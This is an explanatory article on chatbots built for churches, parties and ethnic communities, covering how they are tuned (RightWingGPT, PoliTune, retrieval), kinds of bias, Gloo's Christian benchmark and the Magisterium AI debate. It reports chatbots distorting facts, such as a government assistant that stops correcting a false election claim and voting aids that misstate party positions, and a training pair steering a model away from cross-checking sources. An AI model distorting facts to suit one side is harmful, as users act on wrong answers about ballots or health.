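# Chatbots built for particular communities, and the risk that they reproduce those communities' bias

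## What a community chatbot is and how one is made

A community chatbot is deliberately made to serve one group, such as a church, a political party, an ethnic minority or a nation, and to answer from that group's sources, values or point of view. A default assistant, by contrast, is a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini before any user or operator has adjusted it. Several community chatbots are already in use. Acutis AI, made by two Catholic brothers from the Washington area, does a general assistant's everyday jobs through what one of them calls "a Catholic lens". It had roughly 5,000 users by July 2026, according to Catholic Standard's *As Church weighs AI's future, brothers behind Acutis AI urge Catholics*. Team Mirai, a small Japanese party, set up a chatbot to explain its proposals and collect comments on them. The chatbot had handled nearly 39,000 questions by the time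 The Star published *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026).

Suppose someone asks three chatbots whether the state should execute murderers. A default assistant might set out the arguments from retribution, deterrence and wrongful conviction, and leave the verdict to the user. A Catholic parish's chatbot would probably answer no, give human dignity as the reason and cite the Catechism. The chatbot of a party that campaigns for capital punishment would answer yes, for the worst crimes, and cite the party's manifesto. Tailoring changes the verdict, the reasons and the sources, but it should not change the number of executions reported for last year or what criminologists have found about deterrence. Much of the dispute over community chatbots is about whether a maker can change the verdict without also changing the facts.

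Real chatbots are less clear-cut than these three. Default assistants often take sides. For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, the Washington Post reporter Kevin Schaul (2026) asked the models behind the main products more than two dozen political questions. OpenAI's gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, including arguments against the death penalty, while Google's Gemini offered both sides more than 90 percent of the time. Schaul capped answers at 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side, and OpenAI said it could not replicate the result. A party's chatbot may also be blander than the party. When PoliticsHome asked an AI version of the Labour MP Mark Sewards about the ban on the protest group Palestine Action, the chatbot gave a diplomatic reply supporting dialogue, peaceful action and laws that keep order.

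Members of a church can disagree about its teaching, and so can chatbots built for them. For *Pop Quiz! Which One Is Catholic?*, the traditionalist Catholic site OnePeterFive asked six church chatbots whether people have a natural right to choose and spread any religion free from government interference. Four of the six describe themselves as Catholic. Three of those four affirmed the right, as did an Episcopalian and a Lutheran chatbot, while the fourth, Master Catechism, denied it. The site trimmed the answers and plainly sided with Master Catechism, so the quiz is not a survey. It does show that the instruction "answer as a Catholic" leaves open which Catholic view to give, and that whoever picks the chatbot's documents makes that choice.

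### The stages, and what a group can change at each

Developers build an assistant in layers, and a group can step in at any of them.

A community chatbot is built on a base model, a language model that has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained as an assistant. The model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and training adjusts the parameters so that the fragment that actually came next gets a higher probability. After many repetitions over an enormous collection of text, the model has absorbed grammar, facts and many habits of opinion. It still only continues text, so it may follow a question about the death penalty with an essay, a forum quarrel or more questions.

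A group that built its own base model could decide what goes into that collection, but hardly any can afford to. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, called training large models from scratch financially prohibitive. Most groups instead take a model whose weights are free to download and accept the tendencies it already has. These are stored in the same parameters as the model's knowledge, and nobody can separate them out without retraining. In *Danger in the Machine*, a brief for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, David Rozado (2023) suspected that ChatGPT's left lean came partly from its training text, because news organisations and universities produce so much of the text online and employ mostly left-leaning professionals. He listed this as one of several possible sources and did not test it.

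The next step is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on instructions paired with good answers. A group can write these pairs in its own voice, which is the cheapest way to change the model's parameters. The change affects every conversation, whatever instructions an operator adds later. Anyone who kept a copy of the original model can easily undo the change by going back to it. Without that copy, they must train the tuned model again in the other direction, which is hard and may not work.

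Preference training also changes the parameters, but it does so using comparisons. Someone judges which of two answers is better, and training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. AI companies hire workers to do this, and Rozado pointed out that the workers' own politics or the instructions they receive may influence the result. A parish or party could have its own members judge the answers. Labour is the main expense, unless another model writes both the preferred and rejected answers. Because the method needs a rejected answer, a group has to decide what its chatbot should avoid as well as what it should favour. The choice of what to avoid can do damage, as some of PoliTune's training examples show below.

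A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before every conversation, such as to answer as a Labour MP would or to follow the Catechism on moral questions. Users usually don't see it. An operator can write one in an afternoon and delete it in a second. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so the lean that the model picked up in training remains and can show through. A chatbot also may not lean the way its maker intends. In Schaul's test, Gab's Arya, which its maker advertises as conservative, argued the left-leaning side far more often than the right.

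But a prompt can also affect a chatbot's answers on topics the prompt does not mention. The blog Contemplations on the Tree of Woe describes a right-wing chatbot named Cosmarch, whose system prompt tells it to heed the great tradition of the West and does not mention Covid-19. Its makers did not fine-tune it or give it documents on vaccines, yet it was sceptical of vaccines. The blogger explains this by research on "misalignment generalization", in which retraining a model in one area shifted its behaviour in others. But a prompt does not retrain a model. It seems more likely that, in the text the model learned from, people who write like right-wing philosophers quite often doubt vaccines too, so a prompt that produces the style also produces the doubts. The evidence is anecdotal, since it is one maker's report about one chatbot, with no comparison run.

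Retrieval, finally, means looking up documents when a user asks a question and having the model answer from them. Usually, software cuts a library into short passages and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same to the question, finds the closest passages and inserts them into the prompt. The group shapes the answers by choosing what the library contains. Christian Daily International (2026) restricts its assistant to articles the outlet has published. The German election tool wahl.chat, a student project, answers from the parties' election programmes, according to the Technical University of Munich's page *Wahl.chat*. Changes to the library affect the answers immediately, and the effect ends if the library is removed. On subjects the library does not cover, a maker must either have the chatbot decline or let the underlying model answer as it would without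 the library.

A chatbot with a good library can still give unfaithful answers. Statisticians at TU Dortmund compared two AI voting aids with the Wahl-O-Mat, a long-established German questionnaire that stores each party's position. On a statement that the Greens support, wahl.chat once reported them as opposed and once as neutral. The second tool, wahlweise.info, gave a different position from the stored one in 54 percent of about 400 checks, and once said the Social Democrats opposed support for Ukraine. Libraries also go out of date. Magisterium AI, a Catholic chatbot, once answered "no" when Catholic News Service asked it, for *Catholic chat bot*, whether priests may bless people in same-sex relationships, although the Vatican had recently allowed priests to use their discretion.

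### RightWingGPT

The best-known early demonstration of political fine-tuning dates from February 2023. Rozado had given ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests, and 14 of them placed it on the left. He then set out to build a model with the opposite politics. Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* quotes his description of the target, a model with socially conservative views, free-market economics, support for military intervention, reflexive patriotism and some willingness to trade civil liberties for security. He chose this mixture so that, on a chart with economics on one axis and social authority on the other, the new model's position would be roughly the mirror image of ChatGPT's across the diagonal.

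Rozado started from Davinci, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family and a close relative of ChatGPT, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune over the internet. He assembled 354 right-leaning answers to questions from 11 political tests, and several hundred longer answers to questions with political connotations. He curated these by hand, drawing partly on conservative thinkers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. He reported 489 long answers in his February account, which the forum thread *The Crazy Years* quotes at length, but 224 in the brief he published in March, without explaining the difference. He then used another OpenAI model to rephrase the questions and answers, which expanded the set to 5,282 prompt-answer pairs. Trying out, training and testing the model cost less than 300 dollars in computing.

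RightWingGPT then took political tests that Rozado had kept out of its training data, and it consistently scored right of centre. Using held-out tests prevents a model from scoring well just by repeating memorised answers. However, political questionnaires resemble one another, so training on 11 of them covers most of the questions in a twelfth, which weakens the check. Rozado also let a few people talk to the model in a private demonstration, and all of them agreed that it leaned right.

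The experiment showed that a few hundred curated answers can reverse the stated politics of a large model. The model had already learned grammar and general knowledge in pre-training, so the new examples only had to redirect them. Rozado took this as a warning. He built a partisan chatbot to show how easily it could be done, and his brief argued that chatbots should stay neutral on contested value questions.

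### PoliTune

RightWingGPT depended on a company's service and on one man to collect answers. A year later, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, researchers at Brown University and the University of Michigan, developed PoliTune, a method that requires neither. It works on models that anyone can download and uses another model for most of the editorial work.

The team began with social media posts from Truth Social, a network popular with conservatives, for the right, and from Democratic-leaning Reddit forums for the left. A large open model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, filtered out posts that lacked substance or did not fit the target ideology. For each remaining post, the same model wrote an instruction that the post could answer. It then wrote two new answers to that instruction, a "positive" one in line with the ideology and a "negative" one against it. This produced 9,000 instruction examples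 for the right and 11,000 for the left, along with preference sets of 2,800 and 2,300 examples. The team used this data to tune two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For the preference sets, they used Direct Preference Optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one while keeping the model close to its starting point.

The saving in computing comes from a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original parameters. Most of a language model consists of large tables of numbers, or matrices. Beside a matrix W, LoRA places two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W, and the model then computes with

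W + (α / r) × B × A

Here r, the rank, sets how thin the added matrices A and B are, and α scales their influence. Training adjusts only A and B. Agiza and colleagues set r to 16 and α to 32, which doubles the weight of the correction. A W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a size that occurs in Llama 3 8B, holds about 16.8 million numbers. The corresponding A and B together hold 131,072, less than 1 percent as many. As long as the maker keeps A and B in a separate file, deleting that file restores the original model exactly.

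During training, GPT-4 graded the tuned models' answers from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). The grades moved in the intended direction, as did the models' positions on the Political Compass, a popular online test. Training on plain text, without the question-and-answer format, worked less well, so a group may get weaker results if it trains a model on its archive without first converting the text to questions and answers.

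The quality of the training data also affected the quality of the answers. When asked whether controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, the model trained on raw posts strongly agreed. Its reason, written in lower case, was that unemployment is a sign of a bad economy, which supports the opposite answer. The model trained on machine-written pairs gave a full, orderly argument. A group that wants a presentable chatbot is therefore likely to train it on a large model's version of the group's views, generated from the group's own words.

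The measurements are limited. The list of prompts that GPT-4 graded has five entries, two of them identical, and all are requests for an opinion of a party, a politician or the model's own ideology. They test a model's stated views but not whether it would slant other work, such as a summary of a tax bill.

Agiza and colleagues report no price, but they trained on a single NVIDIA A40, a data-centre graphics card. With 64 examples per update, one pass through the 2,800 right-leaning preference examples takes about 44 updates. If such a card rents for a dollar an hour, a weekend of trial runs would cost around 50 dollars. Some years ago, OpenAI charged 8 dollars per million tokens to tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to From the New World's *Towards a Sane Compromise on AI*. A token is a word or part of one. If Rozado's pairs averaged 200 tokens, one pass through all 5,282 would have cost less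 than 10 dollars at that rate. Rozado's later and more ambitious models, LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT, were trained on partisan magazines and cost about 2,000 dollars in total, according to *How Chatbots became Political*.

The computing for a small political fine-tuning run in 2026 probably costs tens of dollars, and for a careful one perhaps a few thousand. Keeping a chatbot online costs far more, so a group that can afford to run a popular one can also afford to fine-tune it. The makers of a German election chatbot told Euronews (2025) that their running costs had risen from about 250 euros a day to nearly 500, and called this their biggest problem.

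### Four things called bias

Critics and defenders of these systems both use the word "bias", often for different things. Four of them need separate names.

Viewpoint lean is a tendency to favour one side on questions of value or policy. OpenAI's model showed this lean in Schaul's test when it endorsed abolishing the electoral college, which someone can support without getting any facts wrong.

Factual distortion means stating what is false, or leaving out what is known, in a way that suits one side. A chatbot can do this without voicing an opinion. The US government launched an assistant on America.gov on 29 September 2026, and at first it contradicted Donald Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Within days, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), it had stopped commenting on past elections, although it still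 corrected some of the president's other claims. Nobody has established why, but a citizen who asks who won in 2020 no longer gets an answer that the assistant could give, and the omission suits one side. The errors at wahlweise.info made that tool unreliable but not partisan, because they garbled party positions without favouring any party.

Outgroup hostility is the tendency to speak worse of people outside a group than of those inside it. Rozado measured something close to it in OpenAI's January 2023 content filter, which classified text as hateful or not but produced no political statements. He put 356 unflattering adjectives into 19 sentence templates and varied only the group being described. The filter was more likely to flag insults about women than the same insults about men, and insults about Democrats than the same insults about Republicans.

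One-sided choice of sources is the hardest of the four to notice, because each sentence may be true and polite. Christian Daily International's assistant is openly designed to give readers one newsroom's selection of the news. PoliTune's right-leaning training data contain a more troubling example, in which the model is asked how it makes sure its sources on geopolitical history are credible. The preferred answer names the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute, Fox News and Breitbart, and refers to institutions "that share my values". The rejected answer recommends cross-checking several reputable outlets, academic journals and fact-checking sites. Training on this pair steers the model away from cross-checking, even though a right-wing view of tax or immigration does not require that. It also steers the model away from the outlets named in the rejected answer, the New York Times, the Washington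 Post and the BBC, which a conservative could fairly say have leanings of their own.

The parish chatbot from the opening example could have only the lean. It would reject the death penalty on Catholic grounds, but report the deterrence research accurately, cite scholars who disagree with the Church and describe supporters of execution in terms they would accept. Many groups have good reason to want this, because their members come for the lean. Distorted facts hurt members first, since they are the ones who act on a wrong answer about a vaccine or a ballot. Hostility drives away the people a church hopes to convert or a party needs to win over. Peter Cooney, a founder of Acutis AI, wants anyone to be able to ask it questions, Catholic or not. The best sources depend on the question. A believer who asks what the Church teaches wants mostly the Church's documents, but one who asks about a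 drug's side effects is better off with medical sources.

Some groups will not accept this division between facts and values. Rozado, as many people would, treated the claim that vaccines cause autism as a factual matter, and abortion, immigration quotas and the death penalty as matters of value. The blogger behind Cosmarch saw the chatbot's vaccine scepticism as a success and a cause for "considerable hope". Someone who believes the mainstream account is distorted will think that a chatbot that repeats it has failed its community. The tuning recipes do not enforce the division either. PoliTune's filter selected posts for their ideology, and anything else that came with the ideology could pass through. Neither Rozado nor Agiza and colleagues checked whether tuning made their models produce more factual errors or describe the other side more negatively.

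## The case for letting communities build their own

Groups that want their own chatbot usually start by complaining about the default assistants. *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization* (Shiner, 2026) is an interview with Matthew Harvey Sanders, whose company Longbeard makes the Catholic chatbot Magisterium AI. "Infrastructure always carries a worldview," Sanders said, and "whoever owns a system decides what it will and won't say". Longbeard sponsors Crux, the news site that ran the interview.

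The first argument is that no default assistant is neutral. When a user asks how to forgive a friend, any useful answer assumes some view of what forgiveness is for. In a lecture at a London church, Sanders (2025) traced these assumptions to the training text. He argued that the big models have absorbed the whole internet and so reason with "the logic of the crowd".

The second premise is that the resulting bias most affects groups the makers don't belong to. Sanders attributes this partly to missing data. Much Catholic writing was on paper in monasteries and university basements, where no model could learn from it, and Longbeard now runs robotic scanners in Rome to digitise it. A model can misdescribe a tradition because its texts were never digitised, even if nobody at an AI company dislikes that tradition.

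The third premise is that a group may teach its own tradition. Churches run schools and minorities publish newspapers, and few people think they need permission. By the same reasoning, a group may also teach through a chatbot. Sanders appeals to subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that the smallest competent body should decide a matter, and rejects a future in which a few corporations set the moral limits of everyone's AI.

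This argument depends mainly on the right to teach. A church could run a school even if the state schools were perfectly neutral, so refuting both claims about lean would not show that churches should go without chatbots. Those claims make the case more urgent because they imply that believers lose something by using the same assistant as everyone else, which researchers can test.

### Gloo's Christian benchmark

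Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, tried to measure the loss. The lead researchers work for Gloo, an American company that sells technology to churches and Christian organisations. Their benchmark has 807 questions about seven areas of life. About 43 percent have a correct answer. The rest, such as what to do about a persistent feeling of emptiness after a successful career, call for judgement. In December 2025 the researchers tested twenty models, asking each question on its own and without telling the models to answer as a Christian.

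Other language models then graded the answers, each playing an expert in one area. The researchers had an answer key for factual questions. On open questions, the judge graded how well the answer's moral framing fitted a given account of a good life. Judges for the other six areas also looked for relevant points from their own fields, such as generosity in an answer about budgeting. The researchers put the grades on a scale from 0 to 100 and combined them with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root. Scores of 90 and 40 have an ordinary average of 65 but a geometric mean of 60, so a high score in one area makes up less for a low score in another.

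Skytland and colleagues scored 20 models under two sets of criteria, using the same questions and arithmetic for both. The pluralist set is based on what many worldviews share. The Christian set makes each judge a Christian expert and rewards such things as repentance, stewardship and a purpose received from God. The average overall score fell 17 points, from 78 under the pluralist criteria to 61 under the Christian ones. Every model scored lower, by 10 to 22 points.

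| Area | Points lost | Score by Christian criteria | Score by pluralist criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith | 31 | 48 | 79 |
| Happiness | 21 | 61 | 82 |
| Meaning | 19 | 55 | 74 |
| Finances | 16 | 67 | 83 |
| Relationships | 11 | 73 | 84 |
| Character | 10 | 56 | 66 |
| Health | 5 | 75 | 80 |

Skytland and colleagues call the pattern behind these numbers "Procedural Secularism". They define it as avoiding explicit claims about God or ultimate reality, giving priority to individual autonomy and the user's feelings, and using the moral language of therapy or general consensus. In their example, a user cannot forgive a close friend. A typical model recommends forgiveness because it helps the person who forgives, and suggests a journal and a therapist. The answer that scores well also recommends forgiveness, but because God forgave us, and it suggests prayer and a trusted pastor. Neither answer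 denies that God exists, but to a believer, leaving God out as the first answer does is already taking a position.

An obvious objection is that scores dropped because the researchers changed the marking scheme, and answers written for a general audience lost marks for not being Christian. A Buddhist or Marxist marking scheme would very probably produce a drop too. Skytland and colleagues reply that the Christian criteria are "distinct" from the pluralist ones and not a stricter version of them. A model built to do well on the Christian test might, in theory, do badly on the pluralist one. On this view, the drop measures how far two accounts of the good life diverge, and it shows that the pluralist account is one among several. The reply is fair, although the same paper elsewhere calls its Christian criteria "stricter". The scoring rules allow an answer to do well without naming God or citing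 the Bible, yet the researchers list a lack of theological grounding as a recurring weakness, even in answers that fit Christian values.

The benchmark therefore gives decent support to a modest form of the first premise, that default assistants have a recognisable way of handling life's larger questions which differs from the Christian one. It gives almost no support to the second premise, that this lean disadvantages Christians, or believers generally, the most. To show that, someone would have to grade the same answers by Muslim, Jewish, Hindu and atheist criteria and compare the drops. Skytland and colleagues list such comparisons as future work.

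They also leave open whether the instruction "respond from a Christian perspective" would close the gap. Two details of their work suggest that it would close much of it. The researchers note that the models can produce confessional content when someone asks for it directly, and their method relies on language models to act as Christian experts well enough to grade other models. The judges in their reliability check were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. A default assistant that can grade answers from a Christian perspective can presumably also write them. A community would then need only a system prompt, not a specially trained model.

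Gloo, which wrote the test, has an interest in the more expensive conclusion because it sells tuned models. When Gloo (2025) announced the first results, its vice president Nick Skytland, the paper's first author, said the company's tuned models beat others by more than 30 points on faith. The researchers have not published the full question set or the models' answers, though they offer qualified researchers redacted questions and the scoring rules on request. The scores may be right, but outsiders cannot yet check them.

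### The same complaint in politics

US Vice President JD Vance made a political version of the argument in a speech at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026. According to Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026), he called the makers of nearly every powerful model "extremely secular in their religious views and extremely progressive in their politics", with a "possible exception" for Elon Musk. He said that without accountability to the American people, they would build their worldview into every answer and filter what users see. Zimmermann's *Vance warns of political bias in AI models* (2026) also covers the speech.

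Vance attributes the lean to the beliefs of the people who build the models, while Skytland and colleagues at Gloo attribute it to training that rewards answers acceptable to the widest public. Gloo's executive chairman, Pat Gelsinger, said the makers had no particular value system in mind. The benchmark fits the second explanation better. Musk's Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 lost 22 points each, the largest drop, and their Christian score of 63 is barely above average. The highest Christian score, 70, went to Qwen3, from Alibaba, a Chinese company not known for promoting Christianity. If the makers' outlook drove the results, one would expect a different order. However, the questions deliberately avoid party politics, so the scores do not measure the political lean of default assistants, which is tested separately.

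Vance's one example was a story that Anthropic's Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. Even if accurate, the story concerns one piece of software and reveals little about how assistants answer millions of questions. In *Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias*, the journalist Molloy (2026) objected to the exception for Musk, calling him the one developer "who's been caught doing it".

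Vance also draws a different conclusion from the church technologists. He wants the big companies to answer to the public, which would mean changing the assistant that everyone shares. Sanders wants Catholics to have one of their own. A person can accept everything Vance said about developers and still see no need for a conservative chatbot, provided the government can make the default assistants fairer. (Federal rules on ideological neutrality are one attempt.)

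The argument also applies outside American Christianity and the American right. Latimer, a chatbot founded by the entrepreneur John Pasmore and named after the Black inventor Lewis Latimer, serves Black Americans and others who want their history told more fully. It supplements a general model with books, oral histories and material from the New York Amsterdam News, a Black newspaper. The complaint behind it resembles the one about monastery basements, that the internet holds too little of what a community wrote about itself and too much of what others wrote about it. For such a group, adding sources may correct factual distortion as well as supply a point of view.

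### Magisterium AI and Ephrem

Magisterium AI is the best documented of the religious chatbots. Longbeard launched it in July 2023, after Sanders learned that Catholics were asking ChatGPT about doctrine. It retrieves material from a library of papal encyclicals, council decrees, canon law, the Catechism and theological works, and its answers link to the sources. Catholic News Service reported on a demonstration in which Sanders asked what the Church says about Islam. The chatbot answered that the Church "regards Muslims with esteem" and cited six church documents.

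The library grew from 3,600 documents in September 2023 to 26,323 by late April 2025, according to Ang (2025) in *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education*, and ThePrint's *New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings* (2026) put the figure above 32,000. Ang, a theologian in Rome who drew on Longbeard's own reports, gives the most detailed account of the chatbot's use. By April 2025, about 510,000 people had tried it and sent roughly 2.06 million prompts, or about four each, but only 25,973 had registered and 353 had paid for an upgraded account. Most people apparently ask a question or two and leave. That suits Sanders, who calls the product an "off-ramp" that should send people back to their parish, in contrast to chatbots that try to keep users talking. The system also reaches people outside its own website, since another 63 customers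 had built it into their products and the prayer app Hallow uses it to answer questions about the faith.

Sanders tells users never to take an AI's word on faith alone, and the links let them check its answers. The philosopher Philip Larrey was more confident in ChurchLeaders' *Artificial Intelligence Program Poised To Shake up Catholic Education, Doctrine*, saying that because the tool drew only on official documents, "It's never going to give you a wrong or false answer." The outdated reply about blessings for same-sex couples disproves that. The name could also mislead people, since "magisterium" is the Church's word for its teaching authority. The chatbot has a scholarly advisory board, one of whose members appeared in WNYC's *Why the pope wants to 'disarm' AI*, but the Vatican has not formally approved it, according to Catholic Stand's *"Magisterium" is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT*.

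If infrastructure always carries a worldview, that is a problem for Magisterium AI, because its library is Catholic but its language model probably is not. Marc Barnes, a writer at the Catholic magazine New Polity and a fierce critic of the product, believes Longbeard rents the model from one of the large AI companies. Longbeard plans to address the problem with Ephrem, a small language model due in 2027. Sanders wants it to run on a computer in the user's home and store calendars, emails and health records there. When a question is too hard, Ephrem would remove the user's identity, send the question to a large commercial model, and compare the reply with Catholic sources before showing it. If the commercial model treated suffering as meaningless, for example, Ephrem would add that Catholics believe suffering can be redemptive.

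This filter is one of the better ideas in the field because the user would see both the outside answer and the Church's reply to it. The commentary would be one-sided, but that is less confining than a one-sided choice of sources. How well the filter works depends largely on whether a small model can reliably judge a large one's answers, and whether it can flag disagreements about values without also "correcting" facts.

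### Sanders against Barnes

Some of the sharpest opposition to Catholic chatbots comes from Catholics. In *Delete Magisterium AI*, a long reply in New Polity to Sanders's London lecture, Barnes argues that a chatbot is the wrong way to teach the faith even when every answer is correct. He does not dispute the Church's right to teach or, for the most part, the accuracy of the answers.

Barnes gives three reasons. First, talking with a machine is irrational because it cannot converse, and knowing that it is a machine does not excuse doing so, just as knowing that the Golden Calf was a statue did not excuse the Israelites who danced around it. Second, a language model produces even its correct answers by probability, like a die that happens always to land on six, whereas the faith should come to people as something definite. Third, no one means what a chatbot says, as when it wished Barnes peace,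 whereas catechesis, the Church's term for instruction in the faith, is a form of witness in which a believer passes on what other believers saw and heard.

According to Catholic Stand, Sanders replied that people who use the tool are looking something up. He compared it to a card catalogue, with which no scholar seeks communion, and to a law library, which is not a judge. "The AI is not the Magisterium," he wrote. This answers the first objection well as long as the chatbot behaves like a catalogue, but Barnes found that it greeted him with a good morning and recommended a prayer. Ephrem will be even less like a catalogue. According to Forbes, Sanders began work on it after users of Magisterium AI started asking personal moral questions. He describes it as putting a saint in your pocket, and people do converse with saints.

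The objection about probability seems weaker. Every believer learns doctrine from parents, priests and books that are only probably right, and the Church has managed with them. *In Defense of Catholic AI* (Sanders, 2025) similarly answers another critic, the philosopher Lily Abadal, by arguing that no catechist is infallible. Barnes's complaint about responsibility is harder to answer. A parishioner can go back to a priest who misled her, and a bishop can correct him. Longbeard can fix its software, but it is a private company, and its customers can't ask a bishop to correct it.

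Sanders and Barnes also disagree about what people would do without Magisterium AI. In the same letter, Sanders argues that most people online would otherwise turn to a secular chatbot rather than a priest, especially where priests are scarce. Barnes suspects that this is a sales pitch, and notes that the product prompted him to pay after about ten questions. He also points out that young people in his own town live contentedly without smartphones, and that Catholics have made their own newspapers, radio and television for generations while the Western churches emptied, though he grants that these may have slowed the decline. Neither man has evidence of what users did with such questions before the chatbot existed, which would settle the disagreement. Sanders's best story is about one man, a Brazilian programmer who came to argue with the chatbot, is now becoming Catholic, and has since been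 hired by Longbeard.

### Whose version the chatbot gives

The hardest objection for supporters is about which members of a community decide what its tradition is. The right to teach a tradition protects the group from outsiders but does not settle this question, and someone has to decide it if a chatbot presents a single version of the tradition.

Sanders told his London audience that Catholic sources make ideal training material because they do not contradict one another. The National Catholic Reporter, a newspaper on the Church's liberal side, asked Magisterium AI three times what the Church teaches about women deacons. The chatbot replied that the Church definitively teaches that women cannot be ordained as deacons, and that no woman had ever been sacramentally ordained as one. The newspaper said this presented opinion as fact, since Catholics were still debating the question through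 the synod, the Church's worldwide consultation. The chatbot had cited two articles from a conservative academic journal alongside official texts. The newspaper has a side in this dispute, but its complaint about labelling holds whichever side is right, because a reader who sees a journal article and a papal document under the same heading cannot easily tell how much authority each carries.

Adding more documents will not fix this and may make it worse. Larrey's assurance rested on a narrow library of official texts. With a larger library, the chatbot could answer more questions, but its sources would include theologians who disagree, and someone would have to rank them. Ang, who found the chatbot's answers generally nuanced but sometimes thinly sourced, concluded that a Catholic AI needs to grasp theology as a whole, not just have a bigger database. Benedict AI, described in the newsletter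 post *February Grab Bag*, instead draws mainly on the writings of Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI. A Catholic who asks it about the liturgy will therefore get mainly Ratzinger's side of a long-running debate.

Catholics have a pope and councils who can rule on a question, but Protestants have no common authority. If new parents ask a "Christian" chatbot whether to baptise their baby, a Lutheran maker would want it to say yes, and a Baptist maker would want it to say that the child should wait until she can believe for herself. Gloo's benchmark avoids such problems by leaving out the sacraments, church government and culture-war issues, and by basing its definition of Christianity on the Nicene Creed. That is sensible in a test, though it excludes Latter-day Saints, who consider themselves Christians but do not accept the creed's account of the Trinity. A chatbot cannot avoid the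 omitted subjects, because users ask about them. The difficulty is even greater for an ethnic community, because no council can tell Latimer's makers which historians speak for Black Americans.

Dissenting members have the most at stake. Many Catholics reject their Church's teaching on contraception, so a chatbot that gives only the official position is accurate about the institution but gives a poor picture of what its members believe. An adult who dislikes the answer can open ChatGPT instead, but a pupil at a parish school may have less choice. Longbeard offers a version of its platform for schools and parishes.

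Makers could reduce the problem by having the chatbot report disagreements. Asked about women deacons, it could explain that the Church ordains only men and that theologians disagree about whether the matter is closed. This would not make it neutral, and it could still say which view the Church's authorities favour. But somebody must decide which disagreements to mention, and a traditionalist and a reformer would choose differently. In his interview with Shiner, Sanders proposes that a Vatican commission on AI, which Pope Leo XIV approved in May 2026, should help create an authoritative benchmark of fidelity to church teaching. That would give Catholics a recognised standard for judging chatbots, but a chatbot could lose marks for telling a doubtful Catholic how many others share her doubts.

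## The case for one assistant shared by everyone

People who would rather repair the default assistants than replace them, as Vance would, disagree about how much of the assistant should be the same for everyone. In the stricter version, everyone gets the same even-handed answers, so a Baptist and an atheist who ask about euthanasia read much the same text. In the looser version, everyone uses the same system, but it adapts to each person within fixed limits. The Baptist could ask for a Baptist answer and get one, but the system would give her the same figure for last year's euthanasia deaths as it gives everyone else.

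### The same answers for everyone

The Brookings Institution's *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* argues against rival partisan models. It accepts that mainstream chatbots have tended to lean left, which its own tests of seven chatbots mostly confirmed. But it rejects both political pressure to make the big models more conservative and separate models built to lean right, saying these would "further polarize an already siloed information ecosystem". It suggests instead that companies recruit people of varied politics and backgrounds to rate answers in preference training, build safeguards that are harder to get around, and agree on a common way of measuring political bias.

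People who get an AI summary click on fewer links, so they see less that they could check it against. Suppose two neighbours disagree about whether crime in their town has risen. If they ask the same assistant, they start from the same figures and can argue about policing. If each asks a chatbot built for his own side, and the two chatbots use different years or different offences, the neighbours first have to settle which chatbot to believe. A shared assistant also has critics on every side. When a conservative catches a slanted answer about guns and the company fixes it, progressives get the better answer too. A party's own chatbot will probably have fewer users who want to expose its slant.

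This argument is sensible, but its claim about polarisation is a prediction, because Brookings tested how chatbots answer political quizzes, not how partisan chatbots affect their users. A shared assistant also spreads its mistakes to everyone. If it misreports the research on deterrence, users have no rival chatbot to make them doubt it, and will notice only if they still read other sources.

Dennis Petri, who directs the International Institute for Religious Freedom, is more concerned with what a partisan chatbot does to the person using it. In *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions* (Christian Daily International, July 2026), he explains why he turned down an invitation to help train a conservative chatbot. He shares some conservative views and thinks the complaint about Silicon Valley's outlook is "not absurd". But he objects that such a chatbot is tuned to its users'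 beliefs before they type a word, so it mostly returns what they already think. He needs tools that help him find out when he is wrong, and he doubts that any tribe will build one.

That doubt seems too strong. A Catholic who asks Magisterium AI about usury may well learn that he had misunderstood his own Church's teaching. But Petri is probably right that a Catholic chatbot will seldom tell its users they are mistaken on questions that divide Catholics from everyone else. His standard doesn't favour the default assistants either. A progressive who asks a left-leaning assistant about politics won't hear much disagreement, and Petri himself complains of ChatGPT's flattery. He has made a good case for an assistant that challenges each of its users, but giving everyone the same assistant doesn't ensure that.

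If everyone is to share one assistant, how neutral it can be matters a great deal. Stanford researchers argued in June 2025, according to a Brookings summary, that perfect political neutrality is impossible because training text is biased, users bring political signals into the conversation, and even a moderate position is political. For example, an assistant that recommends allowing abortion up to fifteen weeks disagrees with both sides of the abortion debate. The researchers still think companies can approximate neutrality by having an assistant decline political questions, present all the reasonable views, or label slanted answers as slanted.

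Declining to answer protects the company more than it helps the user, and most of the chatbots in the Brookings tests answered after being pressed once or twice. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, calls refusing to discuss a polarising subject "itself a form of agenda" because it favours the status quo. An assistant can avoid this by explaining the arguments without giving its own verdict. Presenting several views is more informative, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and an assistant that gave half its answer on vaccine safety to the sceptics would mislead people. Labelling an answer as one-sided works well when the user has asked for one side, such as a speech against rent control, but less well for a lean the model picked up in training, which it would first have to recognise.

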